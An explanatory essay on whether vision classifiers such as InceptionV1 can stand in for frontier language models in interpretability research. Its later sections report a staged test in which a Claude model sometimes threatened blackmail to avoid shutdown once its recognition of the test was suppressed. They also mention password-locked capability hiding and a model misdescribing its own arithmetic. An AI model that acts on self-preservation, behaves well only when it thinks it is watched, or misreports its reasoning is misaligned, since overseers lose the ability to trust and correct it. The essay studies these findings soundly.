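# Are small vision classifiers valid model organisms for the interpretability of frontier language models?

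## Vision classifiers, language models and the idea of a model organism

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the numbers inside a trained neural network to try to explain how it arrives at its outputs. Developers design a training process that automatically adjusts millions or billions of weights (the network's parameters), so the network can learn to recognise a dog or draft a contract without anyone knowing how it does so. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) compares the research to reverse engineering: researchers break a network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and check whether the hypothesis predicts the network's behaviour.

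Much of the field's early work concerned a single network, InceptionV1. It is a small vision classifier, meaning a network with up to tens of millions of parameters, trained to assign images to fixed classes. Many interpretability researchers now most want to understand frontier language models, the most capable current models, which are trained on text and often other media, then trained further to act as assistants or agents. Researchers have applied ideas from InceptionV1 to language models. How far to trust those ideas in the new setting is a version of an old question in biology, where geneticists study flies partly to learn about people. Geneticists call the fly a model organism, and AI researchers have adopted the term.

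### How an image classifier works

*Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1 under its competition name, GoogLeNet. The network takes a 224-by-224-pixel colour image and returns a probability for each of 1,000 classes, some of them very similar, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. It was trained on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection.

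The basic operation is the convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights that covers one patch of the image at a time. At each patch the network multiplies every weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. Written out, the activation is

a = max(0, Σ wᵢxᵢ + b)

where the xᵢ are the inputs, the wᵢ the weights and b a constant. The same filter then slides across the whole image, which yields a map of where its pattern occurs. InceptionV1's first layer has 64 such filters, and the filters of the next layer read those 64 maps instead of raw pixels. At intervals the network shrinks the maps, so that later filters cover more of the picture. Most of the network consists of nine "Inception modules", each of which runs filters of several sizes (1×1, 3×3 and 5×5) side by side and stacks the results. A last layer turns the final maps into the 1,000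 class scores.

In this setting, a neuron is one filter together with its map, so a vertical edge in the top left corner and one at the bottom right activate the same neuron. Counted this way, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 unique neurons. The Circuits project page on Distill, an online machine learning journal, described that number as large but within reach of a group effort.

The network is small even for its time, with roughly 6.8 million parameters in total across its layers. *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018), a survey, gives 60 million for AlexNet, a classifier from two years earlier, and 138 million for VGG-19. VGG-19 is too large for the definition of "small" above, but it is the same sort of network and appears in the same experiments.

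### How a language model differs

A language model works on text that software has first cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a form that suits interpretability. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer reads from that vector and adds its result to it, so the vector is a running sum of everything computed so far, called the residual stream. The model converts the final sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and it is trained to give a high score to the token that comes next.

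The layers come in two types. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer contains neurons much like those in a classifier and works on each token separately. An attention layer has heads that move information between tokens. Each head computes a value vⱼ = W_V xⱼ from each token's vector xⱼ. It then forms a weighted mixture of these values for token i, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, and adds W_O rᵢ to the residual stream. The matrices W_V and W_O are fixed after training, but the model computes the mixing weights Aᵢⱼ anew for each text from the token vectors.

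This differs from convolutional networks such as InceptionV1, where the weight between a neuron and a neighbouring position is a fixed number that a researcher can inspect. In a transformer, what position i receives from position j depends on the text. The residual stream is also harder to study, because it could be rotated, with the surrounding matrices adjusted to match, and the model would behave exactly as before. Its individual coordinates therefore need not mean anything, and it is not obvious that examining them one at a time, as the Circuits project did with neurons, would work.

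The difference in size adds to the difficulty. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers. According to Elhage and colleagues, the residual stream of a large model can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At that ratio, a model with 96 layers and a stream of ten thousand dimensions would have about 3.8 million neurons, compared with ten thousand in InceptionV1.

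The training also differs. An ImageNet classifier needs to represent whatever helps it separate a thousand labels, many of them dog breeds, whereas predicting the next token can draw on anything people write about. In post-training, developers then show a language model example conversations, followed by pairs of answers, and adjust it towards the better answer in each pair. This stage, which has no equivalent in InceptionV1's training, gives a language model much of the behaviour that safety researchers care about.

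Vision transformers fall between vision classifiers and language models. They take images as input, as classifiers do, but their architecture is close to a language model's, and their training can resemble either. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes them as splitting an image into tiles, projecting the tiles into a sequence of tokens, and applying attention and fully connected layers. This mix makes them useful for finding out which difference between classifiers and language models matters. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision transformers using more than 15,000 responses from people, who judged where in an image a feature fired or what it represented. Models trained with language supervision or without labels were consistently harder for people to interpret than supervised models of matching size. Six models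 is a small sample, but InceptionV1 is also a supervised network, so the result raises the possibility that InceptionV1 is easy to interpret partly because it was trained on labels, rather than because of anything neural networks have in common.

### Features, circuits and superposition

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) supplied most of the working vocabulary, with examples from InceptionV1. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a neuron or as a direction, which is a weighted combination of neurons in one layer. The standard example is curve detectors, a family of neurons in an early layer that fire for curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to its own orientation, and together they cover the full circle. Olah and colleagues tested this by, among other checks, rotating images that made one detector fire and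 observing that its response faded as the detector for the neighbouring orientation began to fire. They also set weights by hand to test whether a detector built on their account of the mechanism would behave like the original.

A circuit is a set of features and connecting weights that together carry out a computation. For example, one neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars using positive weights from window features at the top of its patch and wheel features at the bottom.

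Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues looked for a shared property, such as a shape common to grilles and whiskers, and found none. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to interpreting circuits, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

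Olah and colleagues suggested that such neurons form through superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. In the layer after the car detector, they found the car feature spread over neurons that mainly detect dogs, where they had expected another neuron dedicated to cars. Although an n-dimensional space has only n mutually perpendicular directions, it has exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, which makes room for the extra features. Later layers can tell cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same photograph. Researchers still dispute how much of polysemanticity superposition explains.

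If the superposition hypothesis is right, neurons are the wrong unit of analysis, and researchers need another way to recover the features. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few features in a large learned dictionary. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and having many features active at once, which pushes each dictionary entry towards a single meaning. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to early layers of InceptionV1, found curve detectors that the search through neurons had missed, and split some polysemantic neurons into separate features.

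### From vision to transformers

The work on InceptionV1 began in 2018, when Chris Olah, later at OpenAI, first tried to explain neurons through their weights. *Zoom In* appeared in March 2020 as the opening essay of the Circuits thread, a series whose contributors proposed to go through the whole network neuron by neuron. In 2020 the team estimated that it understood about 3,000 of the 10,000 neurons quite well, with far better coverage in the early layers. The most thorough piece in the series may be *Curve Circuits* (January 2021), which worked out the curve-detecting algorithm from the weights and then rebuilt it by hand. The hand-built neurons approximate the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations.

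*Zoom In* also proposed the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence, which came entirely from vision networks, was anecdotal.

By December 2021 Olah was at Anthropic and had turned to language models in the paper by Elhage and colleagues, which they presented as a successor to the Circuits thread. They wrote that the approach "needs to be significantly rethought in the context of language models", because convolutional networks have nothing like attention heads. They therefore started with transformers of at most two layers, with the MLP layers removed. In these they found induction heads, attention heads that look back for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. For example, once the name Dursley has occurred in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*,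 such a head helps the model complete the name when its beginning appears again. The heads do the same on repeated strings of random tokens, where the statistics of English are no help.

Larger models also form induction heads, so that finding generalized from small transformers to large ones, though it did not come from vision. Elhage and colleagues had less success with MLP layers, where they reported limited success in finding neurons they could interpret individually. These layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters and contain the parts most like InceptionV1's neurons. Interpreting individual neurons, which had worked best in vision, was therefore difficult at first in language models. Sparse autoencoders later eased this difficulty, and by 2024 researchers were applying them to InceptionV1 as well.

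### What biologists mean by a model organism

Ankeny and Leonelli's *Model Organisms* (2020) defines model organisms, in the most general sense, as non-human species that biologists study extensively in the hope that the results will apply to other organisms, especially humans. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) traces the official use of the term to the US National Institutes of Health, which in 2000 listed eight: mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish, the frog *Xenopus*, a roundworm, a social amoeba and budding yeast. Thale cress, a small weed, was added the next year, and by 2007 four more had brought the total to thirteen. Being on the list came to bring status and federal money, and biologists working on other species began to argue that theirs belonged there too.

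Convenience was a major reason for choosing these species. They are cheap to keep and quick to breed, and decades of knowledge and equipment make each new experiment easier. Kaplan, in *Repurposing model organisms in neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists have rarely chosen their organisms for how well they represent other species, although extrapolation depends on it. The Circuits researchers similarly said that InceptionV1 appealed to them because a team could work through all of it.

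In *What's so special about model organisms?*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) distinguish a model's representational target, the phenomenon under study, from its representational scope, the range of organisms to which researchers project the results. In their example, Marcello Malpighi examined frogs' lungs in the late 1600s to study respiration in mammals, whose lungs are much more complex but similar in basic structure. Respiration was the target and mammals were the scope. An organism can be a good model for one target and a poor one for another, and its scope can range from a single species to all life. Claims about scope often rest on what Ankeny and Leonelli call a "promissory note", an assumption that the research does not test. In their later book, they insist that projecting results from one species to others needs empirical justification in each case.

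The distinction between target and scope also applies to interpretability research. Someone who studies curve detectors in InceptionV1 may take edge-finding as the target and other image classifiers as the scope, which is a modest claim. Someone else studying the same neurons may take the target to be how networks build complex features from simple ones, and the scope to be every deep network, including GPT-3. Both can cite the same experiments, but only the second has to explain why a language model should resemble an image classifier.

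Philosophers disagree about whether such an organism represents its target at all. According to the encyclopedia, Levy and Currie instead see a laboratory animal as a specimen, studied as a sample of a wider class. On their account, inferences from the sample to the rest of the class rely on background knowledge that connects them, such as shared ancestry. This view is more demanding for networks, because someone must say what class InceptionV1 and a frontier language model both belong to, and why shared membership would support inferences from one to the other.

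### Two uses of the phrase in AI

AI researchers use "model organism" in two senses. The first, borrowed from biology, is an ordinarily trained network that people study in depth as a sample of networks in general. Sharkey and colleagues use this sense when they ask what the fruit fly of interpretability should be. They find no consensus, but list desirable traits: the network should be open source, cheap and easy to use, and representative of many systems and phenomena, with a training process that others can repeat on public data and several copies trained from different random seeds. Researchers have mostly settled for networks with some of these traits, such as GPT-2. InceptionV1 is cheap to use, but the question here is whether it is representative. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that a field that concentrates on small models risks rewarding methods that fail in the realistic settings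 where safety is at stake.

"Model organism" can also mean a model that researchers have deliberately given a fault. The closest equivalent in biology is a mouse bred to develop tumours. Ward (2026) sorts these models by purpose in *three types of model organism*. Some are worst cases, built to be harder to handle than any real system, such as models that hide an ability until given a password. Researchers make others by changing ordinary training in plausible ways to see whether misbehaviour emerges. A third group is trained directly to have the unwanted trait.

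Models with planted faults raise their own validity problem. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant harmless quirks in two small language models, such as bringing up submarines in any military discussion. They built 61 models this way and tuned them so that those with the same quirk showed it about equally often. How easily interpretability tools could detect the quirk still varied a great deal with the training method, and models that had the quirk mixed into their normal post-training were often among the harder ones to interpret. These model organisms were transformers trained on text, yet they could still mislead researchers about how well the tools would work on faults that arise unplanned.

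InceptionV1 was built to win a competition, and nobody deliberately planted anything in it. If we call it a model organism, we are therefore using the term as biologists do, and the question is whether studying it teaches us about other networks.

### Four kinds of transfer claim

A transfer claim is a claim that a finding about vision networks is also true of language models, or that a method that works on vision networks also works on language models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, lists the transfer of knowledge between models and architectures as an open challenge. It is difficult partly because people use "transfer" to mean different things.

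- The narrowest claims concern particular features and circuits: that a language model contains a counterpart of the curve detector, say, or of the wheels-and-windows circuit for cars. For a model that reads only text, some of these barely make sense, since it has no pixels in which a curve could appear. A model that also takes images is another matter.

- General claims about structure are looser. That features correspond to directions is one, and that networks hold features in superposition is another. So is the claim that certain wiring patterns recur. InceptionV1, for instance, detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways that inhibit each other, and then merges them in neurons that respond to either. A language model could show the same pattern in its handling of, for example, two spellings of a word, without sharing a single feature with InceptionV1.

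- Claims about methods say that a technique which works on one sort of network will work on the other. The traffic here runs both ways. Sharkey and colleagues note that probes, simple classifiers trained to predict a concept from a network's activations, started in language processing and spread to vision afterwards.

- Finally there are warnings about methods. Had someone tested the cat-and-car neuron only on photographs of animals, they would have called it a cat neuron, with plenty of evidence and no hint of the cars. The same mistake is open to anyone who labels a language model's neuron from a narrow set of texts. A warning of this sort asks for much less similarity between the two networks than the other claims do, because it requires only that the same error be possible in both.

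Evidence for one kind of claim may only weakly support another. Sparse autoencoders have extracted interpretable features from both language models and InceptionV1. This supports the claim that methods transfer and, to some extent, the claim that the networks have similar structure, but it doesn't establish whether InceptionV1 and the language models share any features.

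## The case that findings from vision networks generalise

People who expect findings from InceptionV1 to hold in other networks usually rely on the universality hypothesis, that different networks form analogous features and circuits. This is the last of three claims in *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues. The first two are that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and that researchers can rigorously study features and the circuits they form.

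Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative, and modelled the list on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The researchers thought a strong claim was worth stating clearly even if it might also turn out to be wrong.

To show that two networks share a feature, researchers must first show that one network has it, and in 2020 they disagreed about whether the neurons that looked meaningful really were. Sceptics suspected that people were misreading these neurons, and that image classifiers relied mainly on texture or on patterns no person would notice. The case for universality therefore starts with ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1.

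### Seven arguments about ten neurons

Curves made a good test case. They are a small step beyond the edge detectors that almost everyone accepted, and researchers can draw as many of them as they like. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the neurons detect curves:

1. Feature visualization. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to make the neuron fire harder. The result is reliably a picture of curves. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, so the link is causal.
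2. Dataset examples. The ImageNet photographs that make a neuron fire hardest contain curves at the expected angle. Photographs that excite it moderately tend to contain flatter or tilted ones.
3. Synthetic examples. The neurons respond as expected to drawn curves of varying angle, curvature and background, and do not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
4. Joint tuning. This is the rotation test, in which one detector's response fades as its neighbour's grows.
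5. Implementation. Each detector gets its input mainly from simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers. The positive weights from an earlier detector of similar orientation themselves lie along a curve, and detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights there.
6. Use. The later neurons that draw on curve detectors respond to things like circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
7. Handwritten circuits. Neurons that researchers built by hand from their account of the algorithm behave much like the learned ones.

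The first four arguments concern what makes the neurons fire, and the last three concern the weights. The case is strong because it combines the two. A neuron that merely correlated with curves could pass the photograph test, but a copy built from the wrong theory would be unlikely to behave like the original.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) tested one of the ten neurons more closely. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle and images with no curve. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. But the neuron fires in only about 11% of cases, mostly weakly, and Cammarata had noticed no curve in many of the images that activated it weakly. When images are weighted by the activation they cause, curves and imperfect curves account for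 55% of the total.

Cammarata and colleagues attribute much of the remainder to labelling mistakes, because visualizing what had excited the neuron often revealed faint curves in those images. They may well be right, but they are trusting an interpretability tool over the human labels meant to check the interpretation. They also found the neuron fragile. Simple drawings could push it up to 24 standard deviations above its average activation, but barely perceptible changes to a drawing could move the response by several standard deviations.

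Olah and colleagues conceded that the neurons might have some rare second trigger, but the seven arguments together make it hard to doubt that InceptionV1 has curve detectors.

### From one network to several

As evidence for universality, *Zoom In* presented two families of features, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors, each found in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. High-low frequency detectors are neurons that fire when one side of their patch of the image contains fine detail and the other side is smooth, such as a hummingbird's head feathers against a blurred background. Olah and colleagues also reported seeing a couple of low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of buildings and scenes.

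"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes stronger evidence than these anecdotes. Earlier research had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but neurons that detect different features can also correlate. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would fire for the same photographs. A proper test would characterise several features carefully, then show that the same features form in many models and that the same pattern of weights connects them.

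*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) went part of the way. It describes fifteen such neurons in one early layer of InceptionV1, each responding to its own orientation. The neurons that feed them fall into two clusters, one for fine textures and one for smooth ones. The analysis approximates the weight from earlier neuron n, at position (x, y) in a detector's patch, as

W(x, y, n) ≈ h(n)·H(x, y) + l(n)·L(x, y)

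where h and l give each earlier neuron's share in the fine and smooth clusters, and the maps H and L give the places where each cluster excites or inhibits the detector. H and L come out as near mirror images: where fine texture excites the detector, smoothness inhibits it. To get a detector for another orientation, the network uses the same two clusters and turns the maps.

The same analysis of AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50 again produced one fine component and one smooth component, in mirrored positions. In AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, the detectors also sit at almost the same relative depth as in InceptionV1, between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. This is much better evidence than a few similar-looking neurons, because the similarity extends to the circuit. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*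 (2021), Olah called the recurrence of circuits the most remarkable part.

A small oddity in the curve detectors may be equally good evidence. They fire slightly more when short lines stick out from the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Cammarata and colleagues saw this "combing" in many models, including some trained on Places365, and had several explanations but favoured none. Researchers who look for curve detectors will tend to find something that fits the description, but nobody had a reason to look for combing.

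Still, the researchers reported only the cases they happened to notice, and did not publish a count of the InceptionV1 features they had looked for in other networks and failed to find. All the networks are convolutional and learned from photographs, and both families of features belong to the early layers. Olah and colleagues said they did not know whether such low-level features were the exception or the rule. In the 2021 interview, Olah added that features differ increasingly between networks towards the later layers. For example, networks trained on places have neurons for the angle from which a building is viewed, and lack the many dog and cat features of ImageNet networks.

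### What depends on universality

Olah and colleagues thought that circuits research could survive without universality, but would have to become a different kind of research. In their analogy, if every species had cells with entirely different organelles and proteins, biologists would have little reason to study cells in general and might study only a few species that mattered to them.

If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers can compile a "periodic table of visual features" and apply what they learn from one network to the next. If it is mostly false, they will have to concentrate on a handful of models that are especially important to society and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "hope they stop changing every year". Universality could also hold partly, so that some lessons carry over and researchers must learn others afresh for each model. The evidence from Places365 best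 fits this third possibility, since networks share early-layer features but their later layers depend on the training data.

This argument explains why universality would matter, but it is not evidence that universality is true. It does help explain why researchers spent so long on one old classifier. Cammarata and colleagues expected to study the curve neurons for a week and took months, which would be hard to justify if the results applied only to InceptionV1. The first attempt at a catalogue was also far from a periodic table. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts early neurons into families, but it presents only some of these as probably "real" and describes many others as categories of convenience, which one can't expect to find in another network.

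### Reasons to expect the same features

One reason to expect findings to generalise is that neural networks form in similar ways. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), Olah said that people grow networks rather than build them, with the architecture as a scaffold and the training objective as a light towards which the circuits grow. InceptionV1 and language models both contain layers of much the same kind of neuron, and gradient descent trains both by repeatedly nudging every weight in the direction that reduces error. These similarities might well produce similar structures. The analogy also suggests a limit, since InceptionV1 is trained to classify images and a language model to predict text.

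The other reason is that photographs are full of edges, surfaces and repeated shapes, and any network that classifies them well has to pick up some of that structure. A network trained on random noise would not be expected to develop anything a person could recognise. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah suggested that a line is, in some sense, fundamental to reasoning about images, and found it tempting to imagine that an alien's brain would have line detectors too, though he called this "purely supposition".

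These reasons support different claims about what should generalise. If findings generalise because networks are trained in similar ways, then general patterns should recur whatever the network learns about. One such pattern is handling two cases separately and then merging them. Olah and colleagues called these recurring patterns motifs and thought they might matter more in the long run than individual circuits. If findings generalise because of the data, particular features should recur, but only in systems that learn from similar data.

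### A prediction about brains

Olah and colleagues wrote that if artificial networks could predict a feature that biologists then found, it would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. They added that some neuroscientists had named high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. Curve detectors could not count as a prediction because biologists already believed that animals have them.

*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026; first preprint 2023) is the nearest thing to a test. The researchers showed awake mice 5,100 ImageNet photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process visual input. Overnight they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. They used these models to generate 20 images per neuron that differed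 from one another as much as possible while still exciting the modelled neuron to at least 85% of its maximum. The next day they showed the images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, the real responses averaged 75% of the response to the single best image, reasonably close to the model's 85%.

For many neurons, the 20 images shared a fixed pattern in one part of the neuron's patch, while the other part could contain any crop from a particular texture. Images built this way activated the neurons at 86% of the level of the original 20, compared with 31% for images made entirely of texture. In about three quarters of neurons, the texture also had finer detail than the fixed pattern. Ding and colleagues wrote that this closely parallels the high-low frequency detectors of artificial networks, and suggested that both kinds of system may use such neurons to find object boundaries.

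The team did not set out to find high-low frequency detectors in mice. An early abstract, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2022), presents the project as an open-ended study of what mouse neurons respond to and what they ignore. That helps the case, since a team that is not looking for a feature is less likely to talk itself into seeing it. But it also means that nobody had written down beforehand what would count as a match, and the match is loose. InceptionV1 has fifteen of these detectors in the layer where they appear, while most of the mouse neurons showed the frequency difference. The mouse neurons are also defined by their tolerance for shifts in one half of the patch, and nobody defined the artificial ones that way.

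The mouse experiments confirmed that the generated images excite real neurons, but the test of which boundaries excite them most was run on the models. In that test, 99.1% of modelled neurons responded best to an image with an object boundary, and for 39.2% the best boundary was marked by a difference in frequency alone. Because the models are themselves convolutional networks, their responses are not ideal evidence of whether brains resemble convolutional networks.

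In the abstract of their revised preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (2025), Ding, Tran and colleagues suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both biological and artificial systems. They were more careful in the published paper. Its abstract does not mention artificial networks, and in the discussion they write only that the feature "may be" common to both. The result is encouraging for universality, but it falls short of the "extremely strong evidence" that Olah and colleagues had in mind.

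### From images to text

CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, is the artificial network closest to language in this body of evidence. Olah told 80,000 Hours that its early layers, which deal with edges and textures, contain many of the same features as InceptionV1 and other vision models. This extends universality to a new training objective. The features in its last layers, which deal with meaning, were unlike anything his team had seen. One neuron there fires for the colour yellow, for a picture of the word "yellow" and for a picture of the word "lemon".

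Every system in this evidence, including the mouse, processes images. If anything carries over to a text-only model, it will be the general patterns, which similar training was supposed to explain. The mouse result does little to support that explanation. As far as anyone knows, a mouse's brain does not learn by the algorithm that trained InceptionV1. If the two do share a feature, the more likely causes are the visual world they both deal with and their similar layout, since ideas about the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks. A text-only language model shares neither the visual world nor the layout with them.

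## The case for studying frontier language models directly

Even if every network trained on photographs developed the same features, a safety researcher could still see little reason to study InceptionV1, because it does nothing that worries them. It cannot follow instructions, explain an answer, lie about one, or behave better because it has recognised a test.

Studying a language model directly can reveal a mismatch between how it computes an answer and how it says it did. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and later features combine the two. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying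 the 1. Researchers couldn't find this kind of mismatch in InceptionV1, because it doesn't explain its answers.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues expected the language model they studied, which produces one word at a time, to write a rhyming couplet by improvising until the end of the second line and only then looking for a rhyme. They trained a second network with 30 million features to stand in for the model's MLP layers, and used it to trace which features had led to the last word.

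Given a first line that ends in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "habit" instead and changed the middle of the line to lead up to it. When they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" across a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

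The result is more convincing because the researchers had expected the model to improvise. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their tracing method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Silent reasoning

In July 2026 Anthropic published a broader finding. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for representations that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it goes on to do so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at that position and all later ones. They average the effect over positions and a thousand texts:

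J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual final step produces a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to mention something from whatever happens to follow in one text.

The researchers call the representations they found this way the J-space. *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, reports that the J-space holds only dozens of concepts at any moment and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When a prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the J-space, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. After the researchers deleted the J-space's contents, the model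 still wrote fluently and extracted facts from passages about as well as before, but it could do almost no multi-step reasoning.

The name "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes consciously accessible by entering a small shared channel that many parts of the brain can read. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that language models have that whole architecture, and they take no position on whether the models feel anything. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) recall in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that they had several rounds of discussion with Gurnee's team at Anthropic before publication, and that the paper changed partly in response to their questions.

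The most important experiment for safety placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a staged scenario where, as an email assistant, it reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The model did not blackmail the executive, but "fake" and "fictional" were in its J-space before it began writing. When the researchers suppressed these and similar patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail, so its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on recognising the test.

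The Jacobian lens is approximate, covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and gives mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. However, it detected planned rhyme words at the start of the line, which supports the earlier result by a different method. It's hard to see how either finding could have come from studying InceptionV1, which gives one answer about one image, so its task requires no planning.

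### Do the findings hold in other language models?

Both findings come from Anthropic's own models, and results for the rhyme finding are mixed in other models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested couplets on models of more than ten sizes from three open families, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. In every family they could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and the signal grew stronger with model size. They then used activation patching, which replaces activations from one run with those from another, and found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on this information.

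*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard, under which a representation of the planned word must help cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases, such as writing "an" because "accountant" is coming. In couplets, even large models seldom plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* is more positive about planning, and reports that steering (adding a chosen vector to the activations) can change the rhyme in many models. These results may be compatible, because showing that a model can use a rhyme researchers supply is weaker evidence than showing that it normally prepares one.

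A researcher who studies language models directly therefore still has to extrapolate, from Haiku to Llama or from this year's model to next year's. The gap is surely smaller than the one between InceptionV1 and Haiku, but the rhyme experiments show that researchers cannot assume their findings will transfer even across this smaller gap.

The argument from missing capabilities also counts only against claims that a particular behaviour has a counterpart in InceptionV1, and leaves more general claims about transfer open. Malpighi could study respiration in frogs because frogs breathe, but nobody would have used them to study speech. Similarly, an image classifier is useless for studying deception, but researchers might still use one to learn how networks store information or how a method can mislead. Lindsey and colleagues themselves started from polysemantic neurons and superposition, and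 built their 30 million features to get around these problems.

### Open models and ready-made tools

Convenience was one of the main attractions of InceptionV1, but capable language models with downloadable weights have since removed much of that advantage.

Google's Gemma series is perhaps the best example of a model organism in the biologists' sense, because Google trained it in the ordinary way and many people have studied it in depth. It also comes with Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders trained on its activations, so newcomers can study its features without the expense of training their own. Other candidates are less typical. Chinese developers, for example, deliberately train their open models to avoid certain subjects, which makes those models somewhat like animals bred to have a disease.

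Researchers now build interpretability tools for language models. When Anthropic announced the J-space, it released code for the method and a demonstration on open-weight models, so outsiders could try it without access to Claude. Vision researchers have begun to borrow tools from language model research. *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (Joseph, 2024), written in collaboration with Neel Nanda, introduced Prisma, a software library for studying vision transformers. Prisma is based on TransformerLens, a library for studying language models.

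Losing the advantage of convenience hurts the case for vision models, though convenience was never a good reason to think InceptionV1 representative. Gemma's convenience does not make it representative either. In Ma and Rui's experiments, Gemma-3-27B was the only model that relied on the rhyme information at the line break. Anyone who had studied rhyme only in that model and assumed that other language models work the same way would have been wrong about every other model Ma and Rui tested.

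Gemma is also less convenient to study than InceptionV1. A small team can run experiments on it, but no team can expect to inspect it neuron by neuron, or to retrain it dozens of times to see which features recur. How much this matters depends on the research question. Gemma is much more similar to a frontier language model, so a partial account of it is clearly more useful than a thorough account of InceptionV1 to someone who wants to know why a language model deceived its user. The partial account may not be more useful to someone who wants to know whether a method finds everything there is to find.

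### Has interpretability proved useful?

Joseph's post urged researchers to extend interpretability to images and other media because the leading models now handle them. One commenter objected that it was odd to call branching out "crucial" when interpretability had not yet done anything useful in any domain. The commenter compared it to insisting that fusion power research not be limited to plants in the United States, when fusion will eventually need to work in many countries but nobody has yet built a working plant.

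The reader still thought that studying several kinds of network was a reasonable way to spread bets. Another reader replied that the aim of interpretability was to explain how models work, and offered in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt, as a success. Others in the thread doubted that anyone had fully explained it. (A separate comment argued that image models might be easier places to learn general lessons.)

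The complaint was common at the time. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written debate, opens with the view that current work "seems very far from being useful" and that it explains little of models' performance. But this complaint is not a reason to prefer studying language models. If the main obstacle is showing that the approach can work at all, researchers should try it wherever it is most likely to succeed, and the fusion analogy does not show where that is.

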